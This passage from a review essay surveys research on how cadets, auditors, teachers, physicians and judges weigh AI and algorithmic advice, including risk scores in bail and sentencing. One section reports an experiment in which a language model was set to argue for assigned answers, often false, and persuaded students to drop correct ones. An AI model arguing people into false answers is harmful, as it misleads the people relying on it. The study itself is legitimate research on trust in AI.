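These percentages include trials in which the AI was right and could not mislead anyone. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex and other differences. The true gap is probably larger, because these rates include people whose first answer was already wrong and who had no right answer to give up. If accuracy in these rounds was the same as in practice, the cadets gave up about one right answer in nine and the public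 about one in three.

Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets and the public rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 percent and 45.1 percent of trials. They conclude that whatever protected the cadets from wrong advice did not make them more willing to follow correct advice. But the totals imply that they counted everyone who kept their first answer after correct advice as rejecting it, even if that answer already agreed with the AI. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and then saw the AI confirm it would count as having rejected its advice.

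The published totals allow a rough adjustment. If about half of the AI's recommendations were right, and accuracy was again the same as in practice, the cadets corrected between half and three-quarters of their errors after right advice, and the public corrected between a fifth and a third. On these estimates, the cadets were much better at telling good advice from bad, and the public followed wrong advice at least as readily as right advice.

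The cadets, unlike the tutors, were much better than the laypeople at the task. This fits the idea that skill helps people tell correct AI answers from wrong ones, whereas training or status without greater skill only makes them more stubborn. A person who can check the wing shape can test the AI's answer against it, which someone who is guessing can't do.

But other factors could explain the result. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The cadets also scored about twice as high on knowledge of AI. Some members of the public may have been guessing because they weren't paying attention, which would also make them poor judges of advice.

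In a regression that included several participant characteristics, being a cadet predicted fewer switches to wrong answers, but accuracy in the practice rounds did not. This does not rule out skill as the explanation, because skilled participants started with more right answers and so had more opportunities to be misled, which could hide a protective effect.

The cadets paid more attention than the public to information about the adviser. They switched in 8.5 percent of trials when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when told that it was still in training. The public's rates were almost the same for both descriptions (11.7 and 11.4 percent). The description was unrelated to whether the advice was right in this experiment, but such information would often be useful in practice.

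The cadets were about 22 years old and had just learned the task from a guide. They may resemble careful new reviewers more than specialists with 20 years' experience, who have had far longer to build both skill and confidence.

### Knowledge, confidence and feedback

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested only psychology undergraduates in their first three experiments, so those experiments did not compare professionals with laypeople. But the researchers recorded how confident each student was about each question, which shows whether people judge advice better on questions they think they understand.

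The students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model that argued for an assigned answer, whether or not it was correct. In the first two experiments, the first four discussions covered questions that the student had answered with great confidence, half of them correctly. In the first discussion, before the model had a track record, it persuaded students who disagreed with it 84 percent of the time when it was right and 57 percent when it was wrong.

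In the final discussion, which was about a question on which the student had little confidence, the model was about as persuasive arguing for a false answer as for a true one. People evidently had some ability to recognize bad arguments, but only on questions where they already had a firm view. Specialists have firm views on more of the questions in their field, so they should be able to do this more often.

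Confidence offered limited protection. In the third experiment, the model argued against the correct answer each student was most confident in, with confidence averaging 95 percent. Among students who had learned the true answer after each of the four earlier discussions, the model persuaded 67 percent to abandon their correct answer if it had been right in all four, compared with 21 percent if it had been wrong in all four.

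Without this feedback, the model's record made no significant difference. The model persuaded 38 percent of students after four right answers and 48 percent after four wrong ones. In the second experiment, which also gave no feedback, students thought an always-wrong model had made more mistakes than an always-right one, but they still followed the always-wrong model just as often in the final discussion.

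These students' confidence was a poor guide to what they knew. In the first two experiments, they answered only 49 percent of the initial questions correctly, about the same as guessing. Specialists' confidence usually has a better basis, and they may be able to notice that a system is unreliable by checking some answers themselves. On questions they can't check, they are in much the same position as the students who received no feedback.

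## Experiments that change only the adviser's label: auditors, teachers and doctors

The national security professionals in Logg's study resisted advice whether they were told it came from an algorithm or from a person, so they were not reacting only to machines. Other researchers have used the same method with auditors, teachers and doctors, giving randomly chosen groups identical advice and changing only its stated source. If the groups' answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the label caused the difference.

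The design can't show how far the advice itself moved people. Suppose people first value something at 100 and then see advice of 140. If their final answers average 120 when they are told the advice came from a person and 112 when they are told it came from an AI, the AI label has lowered their answers by 8. The label effect would also be 8 if the averages were 138 and 130, but the advice would then have moved both groups at least three-quarters of the way to 140.

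A label effect isn't necessarily a mistake, because someone who knows nothing about a system's accuracy may reasonably trust it less than a respected colleague. Some experimenters therefore describe the two sources as equally accurate or equally well approved.

### Auditors and the client's figure

Auditors check a company's accounts, and some of the figures in those accounts are estimates. A bank, for example, must estimate how much money to set aside for loans that customers won't repay. This estimate depends partly on the value of the property that secures the loans. Setting aside less makes the bank's profits look higher, so its managers may prefer optimistic assumptions. The auditor examines how the managers reached their figure and often compares it with one from a specialist at the audit firm. If the specialist's figure is higher, the auditor decides how large an adjustment to propose.

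An auditor in this position sees two figures, the client's and the specialist's. If she discounts the specialist's figure, she ends up closer to the client's. Auditors are prone to anchoring even when no AI is involved.

Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Man Versus Machine*, found that auditors proposed smaller adjustments when the evidence contradicting the client's figures came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist. An earlier version, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the experiment. The participants were 170 audit seniors from the four largest accounting firms, with about four years' experience on average. They audited a fictional bank, and their firm's evidence suggested that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. Some read that the evidence came from the firm's valuation group, and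 others that it came from an AI system called Amadeus. The researchers described the accuracy and reliability of both sources in the same words.

They also varied how the bank's managers had valued the property. Some auditors read that loan officers and credit analysts had used their own judgment and a variety of methods. Others read that the managers had applied market data systematically. The systematic valuation could still be biased, because the managers had used only the two most favorable of the three price indices that the audit firm considered.

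| Bank's method | Average adjustment: human specialist | Average adjustment: AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Staff judgment | $22.1 million (79% of $28 million) | $19.9 million (71%) |
| Systematic use of market data | $19.8 million (71%) | $11.2 million (40%) |

When the bank's method was systematic, auditors left 60 percent of the disputed amount in the bank's accounts if the opposing evidence came from the AI, and 29 percent if it came from a human specialist. When the bank had relied on staff judgment, the difference between the labels was small enough to be chance. If we treat the bank's figure as the starting point and the audit firm's as the advice, the share of the disputed amount that auditors removed is a rough weight of advice.

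The auditors judged the bank's evidence to be better when its method was systematic, whichever label the opposing evidence carried. Those who thought more highly of the bank's evidence made smaller adjustments, but only when the opposing evidence was labelled as coming from the AI. The label apparently affected how much weight the auditors gave the bank's evidence in their final decision, but not how good they thought it was.

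The finding that the label matters mainly when the client's method is systematic is fragile. The researchers excluded 29 people who gave wrong answers about the source of the firm's evidence or the bank's method. With those people included, the label's effect no longer differed significantly between the two methods (p = 0.16, one-tailed). The experiment dates from 2019 or earlier, and only 4 percent of the participants had worked with an AI system on an audit, so most were reacting to a technology they knew only by reputation.

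The case does not establish that $28 million was the right adjustment, and no one can verify most real estimates of this kind. But the managers' selective use of price indices suggests that their figure was too favorable. If so, resisting the AI's evidence made auditors less independent of their client.

### Adaptable algorithms

Auditors' reliance on an algorithm also depends on how their firm describes it. In *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates* (Ulla and Commerford, 2023), auditors assessed a client's patent valuation using evidence from their firm's algorithm, which disagreed with the client. Some read that the algorithm could learn from new information, and others read that it was static. Economic information in the case suggested either high or low uncertainty about an important input.

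When uncertainty was high, auditors proposed larger adjustments if the algorithm could learn than if it was static. Greater uncertainty made them rely less on the static algorithm, but there was no sign that it did so for the learning one. At low uncertainty, the difference between the two algorithms was much smaller, according to Gies Business' *Study* (2025), a university article about the published version.

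In a second experiment, people with business degrees played corporate accounting managers. They estimated the patent's value, saw the algorithm's figure and could then revise their estimate, so the researchers could calculate a weight of advice. The pattern was the same, so a preference for adaptable systems in uncertain conditions doesn't seem to depend on training as an auditor.

Auditors preferred the learning algorithm to the static one, even though they have to document the basis for their conclusions and a fixed rule is easier to explain. This suggests that opacity isn't the main reason they discount AI evidence. Their preference may also have been sensible, because a system that can adjust has an advantage when conditions are changing. But a system that can learn hasn't necessarily learned well, and an auditor who relies on the description alone could trust a bad one too much.

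### Threats to professional identity

Experienced auditors may also discount AI because it makes them feel less competent. Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026) tested this in two experiments in *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* They first asked auditors to rank their own professional skills. Most put analytical thinking and problem solving near the top, and advanced data analytics and IT near the bottom. Audit firms now emphasize those digital skills, which could make auditors who built their careers on accounting knowledge feel that their expertise is losing value.

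Some of the auditors then wrote about their strongest skills and others about their weakest. Next, the auditors assessed the discount rate that a client's managers had used to value an asset. A discount rate converts future payments into a present value, and small changes in the rate can change that value substantially. For example, $100 due in ten years is worth about $61 today at 5 percent, but only $51 at 7 percent. The managers' rate was aggressive, and a valuation specialist pointed this out in every version of the case. The versions differed only in how heavily the specialist had relied on AI.

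Auditors who had written about their weakest skills gave the advice less weight when the specialist had relied heavily on AI. They also judged that specialist less competent, although the qualifications and conclusions were the same in every version. Auditors who had written about their strongest skills did not discount the advice for heavy AI use.

Moone (2026), in *Study*, a university article about the research, reports that the participants came from Dutch audit firms and training events and completed the experiments on paper. In the second experiment, a further, neutral group wrote about their commute. Auditors who had written about their strengths gave AI-supported advice more weight than the neutral group did, which fits the researchers' suggestion that many auditors feel somewhat threatened even when nobody has just reminded them of their weaknesses.

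Because the researchers assigned the writing tasks, this is better evidence that feeling threatened causes distrust of AI than a survey that found the two together. But the tasks may have changed more than how threatened the auditors felt. An auditor who has just described her weak data skills may reasonably conclude that she couldn't check or defend an AI-based figure. The harsher view of the specialist looks more like self-defense than caution, though some auditors may have thought a competent specialist wouldn't need to rely so heavily on AI.

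The specialist's advice was also sound in every version, so we don't know whether writing about their strengths makes auditors better judges of AI-supported advice or just more willing to accept it. If it only makes them more willing, the exercise would also make them more willing to accept an AI's mistakes.

### The missing test in auditing

None of these audit experiments planted an error in the AI's evidence, so they can't show how often auditors would catch a bad figure. They show only when auditors make too little use of a reasonable one. Auditors could plausibly make either mistake. *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) notes that inspectors from the US audit regulator have repeatedly found deficiencies in how auditors use specialists. Some regulators also worry that auditors will rely too heavily on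 advanced technology.

Seethamraju and Hecimovic observed that audit firms were prepared to manage automation bias and the loss of skills, for example by controlling how they introduce AI tools and by training early-career auditors. Their study was qualitative, so it doesn't measure how often auditors accept wrong output. A direct test would give some auditors AI evidence with a planted error, such as a group of loans counted twice, and compare their adjustments with those of auditors who saw correct AI evidence or none.

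### Greek teachers and a wrong mark

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) combined planted errors with a change in the adviser's label. They recruited 1,339 teachers in Greece with an average of about 20 years' experience. Each teacher reviewed a student's work on an exercise with five answers and saw a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, attributed to either a colleague or an AI grading system.

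A list showed which of the answers were correct. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was 3 points too low. Others saw only one, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was 3 points too high. The researchers measured how far each teacher's final mark was from the fair mark.

| | Error left: colleague's mark | Error left: AI's mark | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
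|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Suggestion too generous (fair mark 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the suggestion was too harsh, the remaining error was 22 percent larger under the AI label, after adjusting for the teachers' subjects, counties and other characteristics. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14 percent.

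When the suggestion was too generous, the label made no significant difference, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the label had no effect on generous marks. The contrast between the two scenarios may still be real, because an analysis of both together found that the label's effect differed significantly between them.

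The difference between the labels was much smaller than the error that remained under both. Teachers who thought a colleague had suggested the mark still ended between 1.4 and 1.9 points from the fair one. We can't attribute all of that error to anchoring, because no group marked the work without a suggestion. A teacher who gives 4 to work worth 2 may be following a suggested 5 or rewarding effort. Some participants said they consider illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances when they grade.

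The experiment also required little teaching expertise, since anyone could work out the fair mark by counting the correct answers on the list. It therefore tested whether teachers would overrule a visible mistake, whereas grading an essay also requires them to find it. The label's effect on harsh marks did not vary significantly with years of teaching experience. It was larger among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, though these differences are uncertain.

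Goulas and colleagues argue that teachers let the harsh AI mark stand because they saw the AI as competent and responsible for its decisions. The evidence for this is confusing, because their statistical analysis links the AI label to larger errors through perceived ability, yet they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability lower than the colleague's in both scenarios. The gap was smaller when the mark was harsh, which gives some support to the idea that strictness made the AI look more competent. But teachers gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so they may have been justifying those choices.

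The teachers were somewhat skeptical of AI grading. On a scale from −5 to +5, they averaged −1.0 for willingness to let AI grade and −1.3 for its ethical acceptability. They still left more of the AI's harsh error in place, much as the radiologists' low opinion of supposed AI advice didn't protect their diagnoses.

Teachers who defer to a harsh AI mark might also defer to a correct one, but this experiment contained no correct suggestions. The same researchers have registered a follow-up, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (2025), to test whether explanations and other cues help teachers tell good AI advice from bad.

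### Danish doctors and two equally accurate signals

A label effect is easier to judge when we know how far the advice should have moved people. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026), a discussion paper that has not been peer reviewed, provides such a benchmark. At the end of 2025, the researchers gave 372 Danish primary care physicians written cases of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. The physicians estimated the probability of infection, saw a positive or negative signal, and estimated the probability again.

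One group's signal was the result of a dipstick, a common test strip that detects signs of infection in urine. The other group's signal was the prediction of a hypothetical AI tool that used the dipstick result and the patient's medical history. Both groups learned that their signal caught 80 percent of infections and cleared 60 percent of patients without one.

A positive signal is then twice as likely in an infected patient as in an uninfected one (80 percent against 40). A negative signal is only a third as likely (20 percent against 60). Under Bayes' rule, a physician should multiply the odds of infection by 2 after a positive signal and by 1/3 after a negative one. The negative signal is more informative, so it should move her odds further. Huang and colleagues estimated how strongly physicians responded to each signal. For a physician who starts at 50 percent, their estimates imply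 the following.

| Probability of infection, starting from 50% | Bayes' rule | Dipstick | AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a positive signal | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| After a negative signal | 25% | 23% | 35% |

The physicians responded to dipstick results almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires, but they responded too weakly to the AI, especially when its prediction was negative. Across all cases, they changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result and 10.9 after an AI prediction, or 41 percent less.

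Much of the difference came from physicians who barely used the AI. About 34 percent of those who saw AI predictions changed their estimate by less than three points in at least four of the six cases, compared with 7 percent of those who saw dipstick results. The other physicians who saw AI predictions responded to a positive prediction as strongly as to a positive dipstick, but they gave negative predictions too little weight.

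Huang and colleagues suggest that medical training explains this. Physicians learn that the dipstick is better at ruling an infection out than at confirming one, so they know to take a negative result seriously. They had no such rule for the AI and didn't work one out from the percentages on the screen, so their skill with the dipstick didn't transfer to an unfamiliar source with identical accuracy.

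This affected treatment. After a negative signal, physicians who had planned to prescribe antibiotics were 15 percentage points less likely to change their minds if the signal was labelled as coming from the AI. After a positive signal, the label made no significant difference to prescribing.

The AI based its predictions partly on facts the physicians already had, such as the patient's age, other illnesses and prescriptions. That overlap could justify giving a prediction less weight than an independent test, but the physicians probably weren't allowing for it. In a later stage of the experiment, physicians saw an AI prediction and a dipstick result together, and the researchers told some of them that the AI had already used the dipstick result. Those physicians should have moved about 7 points less than physicians who saw independent signals, but the two groups moved by almost the same amount.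 The physicians who were told about the overlap ignored it even though it was stated on screen, and the overlap with the case details was less obvious.

The alternative to the AI was a familiar test, not a human adviser, so the experiment doesn't demonstrate algorithm aversion in the strict sense. Physicians might have been just as wary of a new laboratory test. But their comments suggest that the AI label played a part. Those who mentioned distrust of the tool or its lack of transparency were less likely to use it, and one wrote that they didn't trust AI yet. None mentioned legal liability, perhaps because malpractice lawsuits are very rare in Denmark.

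Physicians who ignored the AI did not appear to be better doctors. Their clinics had similar antibiotic prescribing rates and similar numbers of avoidable hospital admissions for urinary infections. But they were more likely to work in clinics that relied heavily on telephone consultations and less likely to work in clinics with many email and video consultations.

### Why the professions differ

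Auditors and Danish physicians gave advice less weight when it came from an AI, while Greek teachers stayed closer to a harsh mark when it came from an AI. The choice of comparison may explain part of this difference. Researchers compared the AI with a valuation specialist, who knows more about valuation than auditors do, with a test the physicians had used for years, and with a colleague of the teachers. People who trust an AI more than an ordinary colleague but less than a specialist would produce both results even if their attitudes to AI were the same. The teachers rated the colleague higher than the AI, which counts against this explanation unless they formed those ratings partly after the fact.

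Strictness alone doesn't explain the pattern. Teachers may have taken a harsh mark as a sign of rigor, but auditors discounted the AI's evidence in the audit experiment even though it was also the stricter of the two figures. Unlike the teachers in the experiment, who had nobody to persuade, an auditor who accepts a strict figure has to defend it to a client who objects, and may find that harder when no human specialist can explain it.

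If auditors do worry about persuading the client, they may be overestimating the problem. In an experiment reported in *The Impact of AI-Generated Audit Evidence on Auditor-Client Negotiations*, client managers received proposed adjustments to their accounts. When an adjustment was within the range they expected, they were willing to concede more if the supporting evidence came from AI than from a human specialist. The AI label thus seems to make evidence more convincing to client managers but less convincing to auditors.

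The consequences of an error may also matter. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, start from evidence that people punish algorithms more than humans for mistakes. They found that a good but imperfect record increased reliance on an algorithm less than on a human. This gap was larger for decisions about financial reports than for decisions about running a business. Auditors work on financial reports, where a mistake can bring regulatory trouble, so they may be especially unforgiving when a system that is usually right makes a mistake.

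Chatbots became more common between the experiments, which may also explain why their results differ. Few of Commerford's auditors had used AI on an audit, whereas 48 percent of the Greek teachers used AI tools at least weekly to prepare lessons. But more than 80 percent of the Danish physicians said they knew generative AI, and they were no more likely to use the diagnostic tool than those who didn't. General familiarity with AI evidently isn't enough to make professionals rely on it in their own field.

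Comfort with technology at work fits the results better. Teachers who felt confident with technology deferred more to the harsh AI mark, physicians from more digital clinics used the AI's predictions more, and auditors discounted AI-supported advice after thinking about skills that were often digital. This comfort is different from domain expertise, and it didn't guarantee better decisions. It was associated with greater use of an informative signal in Denmark but with greater acceptance of an obvious mistake in Greece.

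## Court records and legal experiments

Judges in many American courts receive a computed score for each defendant and then decide as they see fit. Court records let researchers see what experienced officials did with such advice in tens of thousands of real cases, but the records rarely show whether a decision was right.

### Risk scores and how they reach a judge

A risk score ranks defendants by how likely they are to commit another crime or miss a court date. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, describe almost all risk-scoring tools as weighted checklists. Developers use old court and police records to find which facts, such as age and earlier convictions, are correlated with reoffending, and give each fact points. A defendant's score is the total.

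Most of these tools use older statistical methods rather than machine learning, according to the review *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), although journalists and some researchers call them AI. The tools also give judges a score without the kind of argument a chatbot supplies, so judges' responses to scores are weak evidence of how they would respond to a fluent memo from one.

The scores contain some information, but not much. Suppose we pick one defendant who later offended or missed court and one who did neither. A review of six pretrial tools, cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, implies that the tools would score the first person higher in 64 to 73 percent of such pairs, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. A judge would lose useful information by ignoring the score, but could improve on it by knowing a relevant fact missing from the checklist.

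Risk scores reach judges in different ways. In Kentucky, a court officer telephoned the judge within 24 hours of an arrest and described the case, and the judge set bail a few minutes later. The officer gave the risk level (low, moderate or high) but not the points. Before sentencing, judges often see the score in a report on the defendant's background. *State v. Loomis* (2017), a Harvard Law Review comment, discusses a Wisconsin ruling that requires a written warning about the score's limits.

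Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, distinguishes predictions, such as "moderate risk", from recommendations, such as "release without bail money". The two often appear together, but turning a prediction into a recommendation requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable. The judge can almost always reject the recommendation.

### Sentencing in Virginia

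In July 2002, Virginia introduced a statewide risk score for people convicted of drug, fraud or larceny offenses. It applied to those with no violent convictions for whom the sentencing guidelines would otherwise recommend jail or prison. The state wanted to divert the lowest-risk quarter to probation or a shorter jail term. The judge received a cover sheet with a box labeled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which was checked if the defendant scored below a cutoff. The pages behind it showed the score itself but not the probability of reoffending.

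Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who scored just below the cutoff with those who scored just above it. The groups were nearly alike, but only the first had a check mark. Defendants with the mark were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter.

This is good evidence that the recommendation influenced real sentences, but it isn't evidence of bias, because the judges had sound reasons to respond. A judge who looked only at the box learned that the defendant belonged to the lowest-risk group. The box also reflected a state policy of keeping such people out of jail where possible. Some of the influence was on prosecutors, since most convictions come from guilty pleas and the score was available during plea negotiations.

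Stevenson and Doleac found that judges still gave alternative sentences to less than half of the nonviolent offenders recommended for them. *Judging Risk*, an article on how judges use risk assessment, describes a similar finding by a federal judge, that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from pretrial staff's release recommendations as much as 66 percent of the time.

Stevenson and Doleac estimated the score's overall effect by comparing eligible and ineligible defendants before and after its introduction. Total incarceration for nonviolent offenders did not change, but low-scoring defendants got shorter sentences and high-scoring defendants got longer ones. The researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if this shift had put the more dangerous people in prison. Judges also appeared to use the score less over time.

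Part of the explanation is that judges had other goals. Young people reoffend more, so the checklist gave them high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After courts began using the score, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points. A judge who spares a 19-year-old with a high score may agree with the prediction and still think prison would be unjust. Such a judge may not have made a mistake, unlike a doctor who rejects correct advice in an X-ray experiment.

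In a later study, Yi-Jen Ho and colleagues examined more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions from the same state's records (Tulane University, *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, 2024). The recommendation raised low-risk offenders' chance of avoiding incarceration by 16 percent for drug crimes, 11 percent for fraud and 6 percent for larceny, and shortened their jail terms by nearly a month on average. These results fit Stevenson and Doleac's, since Ho's figures concern the low-risk defendants who gained from the system.

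Pennsylvania's sentencing tool, introduced in 2020, seems to have had even less influence. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) examines resistance to the tool. A summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, drawing on interviews with 23 criminal judges and other legal officials, reports that judges routinely ignored it and called it "useless" and "a waste of time". Some did not know their courts were supposed to use it.

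Interviews may not reveal what influenced a decision. The estate agents described earlier were affected by the listing price but denied it. But a judge who has never heard of a score can't have anchored on it.

### Bail in Kentucky

Albright's study shows that judges moved substantially toward a recommendation that gave them no new information about the defendant. From March 2011, Kentucky used the same checklist to predict whether a defendant would be rearrested or miss court. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation that judges set "lenient bail", meaning release without having to post money, for anyone at low or moderate risk. A judge who disagreed only had to give a reason by telephone, and a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

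Albright analyzed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Only low-risk and moderate-risk cases began receiving a recommendation, so the high-risk cases show what would have happened without one. Lenient bail became about 50 percent more common in the low-risk and moderate-risk cases.

Some of that increase may have come from the prediction, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80 percent of cases. After accounting for the remaining cases, she attributes an increase of 30 to 40 percent to the recommendation itself, for cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced only misdemeanor charges and had none of the listed risk factors, although judges could easily have seen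 that these defendants were low-risk without a checklist.

Even so, the judges kept a good deal of independence. About 90 percent of cases qualified for the recommendation, but judges had set lenient bail in only 32 percent of cases before it existed. If the rate was similar among qualifying cases, raising it by half would still leave judges rejecting the recommendation about half the time. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), using Kentucky and Virginia as case studies, also stress that the effects of these tools depend on how judges use them.

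Albright thinks the recommendation worked by reducing the blame a judge would face. Suppose a judge gives a weight of 10 to being blamed for a released defendant's crime and a weight of 2 to the drawbacks of setting money bail. She will set money bail whenever the risk of a crime is above 20 percent. If she can say afterwards that she followed the state's recommendation, the weight of the blame might fall to 5, and she will set money bail only when the risk is above 40 percent. This changes many of her decisions without changing her estimate of any defendant's risk.

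Anchoring would also have increased lenient bail, so the records can't separate the two explanations. Some judges may simply have felt they should respect the legislature's wishes. But other evidence suggests that blame matters. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for reelection were much more likely just before the vote to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct by released defendants hardly changed.

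Virginia's separate score for sex offenders supports the same conclusion. The score could authorize longer sentences but not shorter ones. Even so, average sentences for people convicted of rape fell after its introduction. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges who wanted to be lenient. Participants in most laboratory experiments do not need such protection, so those experiments may leave out some reasons why professionals follow or reject advice at work.

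### Judging the overrides

To learn whether judges can tell good recommendations from bad, we need to know how their overrides turned out. Ho's study offers a suggestive comparison among offenders for whom the Virginia tool recommended an alternative sentence. About 14 percent reoffended when the judge agreed, and about 26 percent did when the judge chose incarceration instead. Ho concludes that following the tool's advice reduces both incarceration and reoffending.

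The same numbers could mean the judges had good judgment. A judge who overrides selectively will jail the low-scoring defendants who seem most dangerous, perhaps because of threats or a relapse that the checklist left out. If she is right about them, they will reoffend more than the people she spared, even if jail has no effect on reoffending. Jail could also have made them more likely to reoffend, but Stevenson and Doleac's comparison around the cutoff is evidence against that. They found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing, partly because people in prison can't commit crimes outside it.

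However, not all the overrides reflected insight, because discretion lets judges act on prejudice as well as on knowledge the checklist lacks. Ho found that judges disproportionately denied alternative sentences to Black defendants whom the tool rated low-risk. These defendants were 6 percent less likely to get probation than similar white defendants, and their jail terms averaged a month longer.

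Bail decisions raise a harder problem, because we can't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them are rearrested or miss court. The other 40 stay in jail, and anywhere from none to all of them could have been rearrested or missed court if released. If a tool had recommended releasing those 40, we couldn't tell how many of the judge's 40 overrides were good.

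Researchers can recover some of the missing information where courts assign cases to judges at random. Suppose a more lenient judge receives a similar mix of 100 defendants and releases 80, of whom 20 are rearrested or miss court. If she released everyone the first judge would have released, the 20 additional people account for 8 of those incidents. Researchers can use this 40 percent rate as evidence about people whom the first judge would have detained. They still have to make assumptions about the 20 whom even the lenient judge kept in jail.

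Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) built on this idea in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They studied pretrial decisions from October 2016 in a US city where judges could lawfully consider only the risk of misconduct before trial. This removes most of the problem of judges pursuing other goals. When they overrode the algorithm, 90 percent of the judges did worse than it would have. Most would have done about as well overriding cases at random. The remaining 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

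According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the study covered 62 judges, so the successful group had only about six members, and the evidence on what set them apart is suggestive at best. They seem to have made better use of facts that the algorithm lacked. For example, they were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial.

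All of these judges held the same office, and most of them could not tell which recommendations to reject. How strongly this counts against the protective value of expertise depends on what judges are expert in, since knowing the law and running a courtroom are different skills from predicting behavior. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues in which bail judges released defendants with a 75 percent predicted risk nearly as often as those with a 48 percent risk. The judges paid too much attention to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people arrested for something minor.

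Judges also get little chance to learn from their bail decisions. A judge hears when someone she released commits a serious crime, but never finds out whether someone she jailed would have returned to court without trouble. A radiologist who overrules an AI system may eventually see a biopsy result, but a judge who overrules a recommendation to release someone gets no such feedback and could repeat the same error for years.

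### A randomized trial with real defendants

Randomizing whether a judge sees a score avoids many of these problems. Imai and colleagues did this in what Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the first field trial of its kind. In each of 1,891 cases, they randomly chose whether the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a nine-item pretrial checklist.

Judges who saw the assessment followed its recommendation about 70 percent of the time. But their error rates did not differ significantly from those in the cases without it, whether the error was harshness toward someone who would not have offended or leniency toward someone who would. The result was the same for men and women and across racial groups.

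The 70 percent figure probably overstates the assessment's influence, because judges would have agreed with many of its recommendations anyway, as clinicians did in the endoscopy study. A more informative measure compares that figure with how often judges who did not see the assessment chose what it recommended.

The trial could also have missed a modest effect. The outcomes it tracked occurred in close to 30 percent of cases. If the two groups were equal in size, the margin of error on a difference between them would be about 4 percentage points, and it would be wider for any measure that used only some of the cases.

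A further analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the assessment's recommendations were wrong more often than the decisions of judges who worked without it, mainly because the assessment called for cash bail when it wasn't needed. Judges in that court were right not to follow every recommendation, whereas most judges in Angelova's city would have done better to override less. The two studies used different tools, courts and statistical methods, so their results may not conflict. Neither result supports a general rule about whether judges should defer.

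Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance on risk scores. That seems fair as a description of averages, since judges often override the scores and the scores have had little effect overall. But a small average effect could include many cases in which a judge accepted a bad score, and none of these studies tested for this by inserting errors.

Albright describes a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of cases in which someone had miscalculated the sentence that the guidelines recommended. These accidental mistakes are close to the planted errors used in experiments. Recommendations that were too high or too low still affected the sentences, despite the judges' legal experience. The advice came from a simple formula, not an AI system, and the judges could in principle have checked the calculation.

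### Laypeople with risk scores

Experiments with laypeople allow controls that court records don't, and most have found small effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that participants in a 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues changed their prediction in 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another 2019 experiment, by Green and Chen, the advice made people more accurate, but they remained much less accurate than the algorithm alone.

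Two online experiments with COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, show that a large effect can look small. In the first, 225 workers from Mechanical Turk read short profiles of 40 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted who would commit another crime within two years. Workers who saw only the profiles were right 54.2 percent of the time, and those who also saw the COMPAS score were right 51.0 percent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. COMPAS alone was right 65.0 percent of the time. Adding a warning modeled on the one Wisconsin requires made no significant difference either.

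The displayed score did influence the workers' ratings in the second experiment. One group saw scores lowered by three points and another saw them raised by three, within the limits of a ten-point scale. The average ratings for the same defendants were 3.88 and 5.96, respectively. The displayed scores differed by at most six points, so the ratings moved by at least a third of the gap between them. The share was similar among judges and prosecutors who heard a number in a journalist's question.

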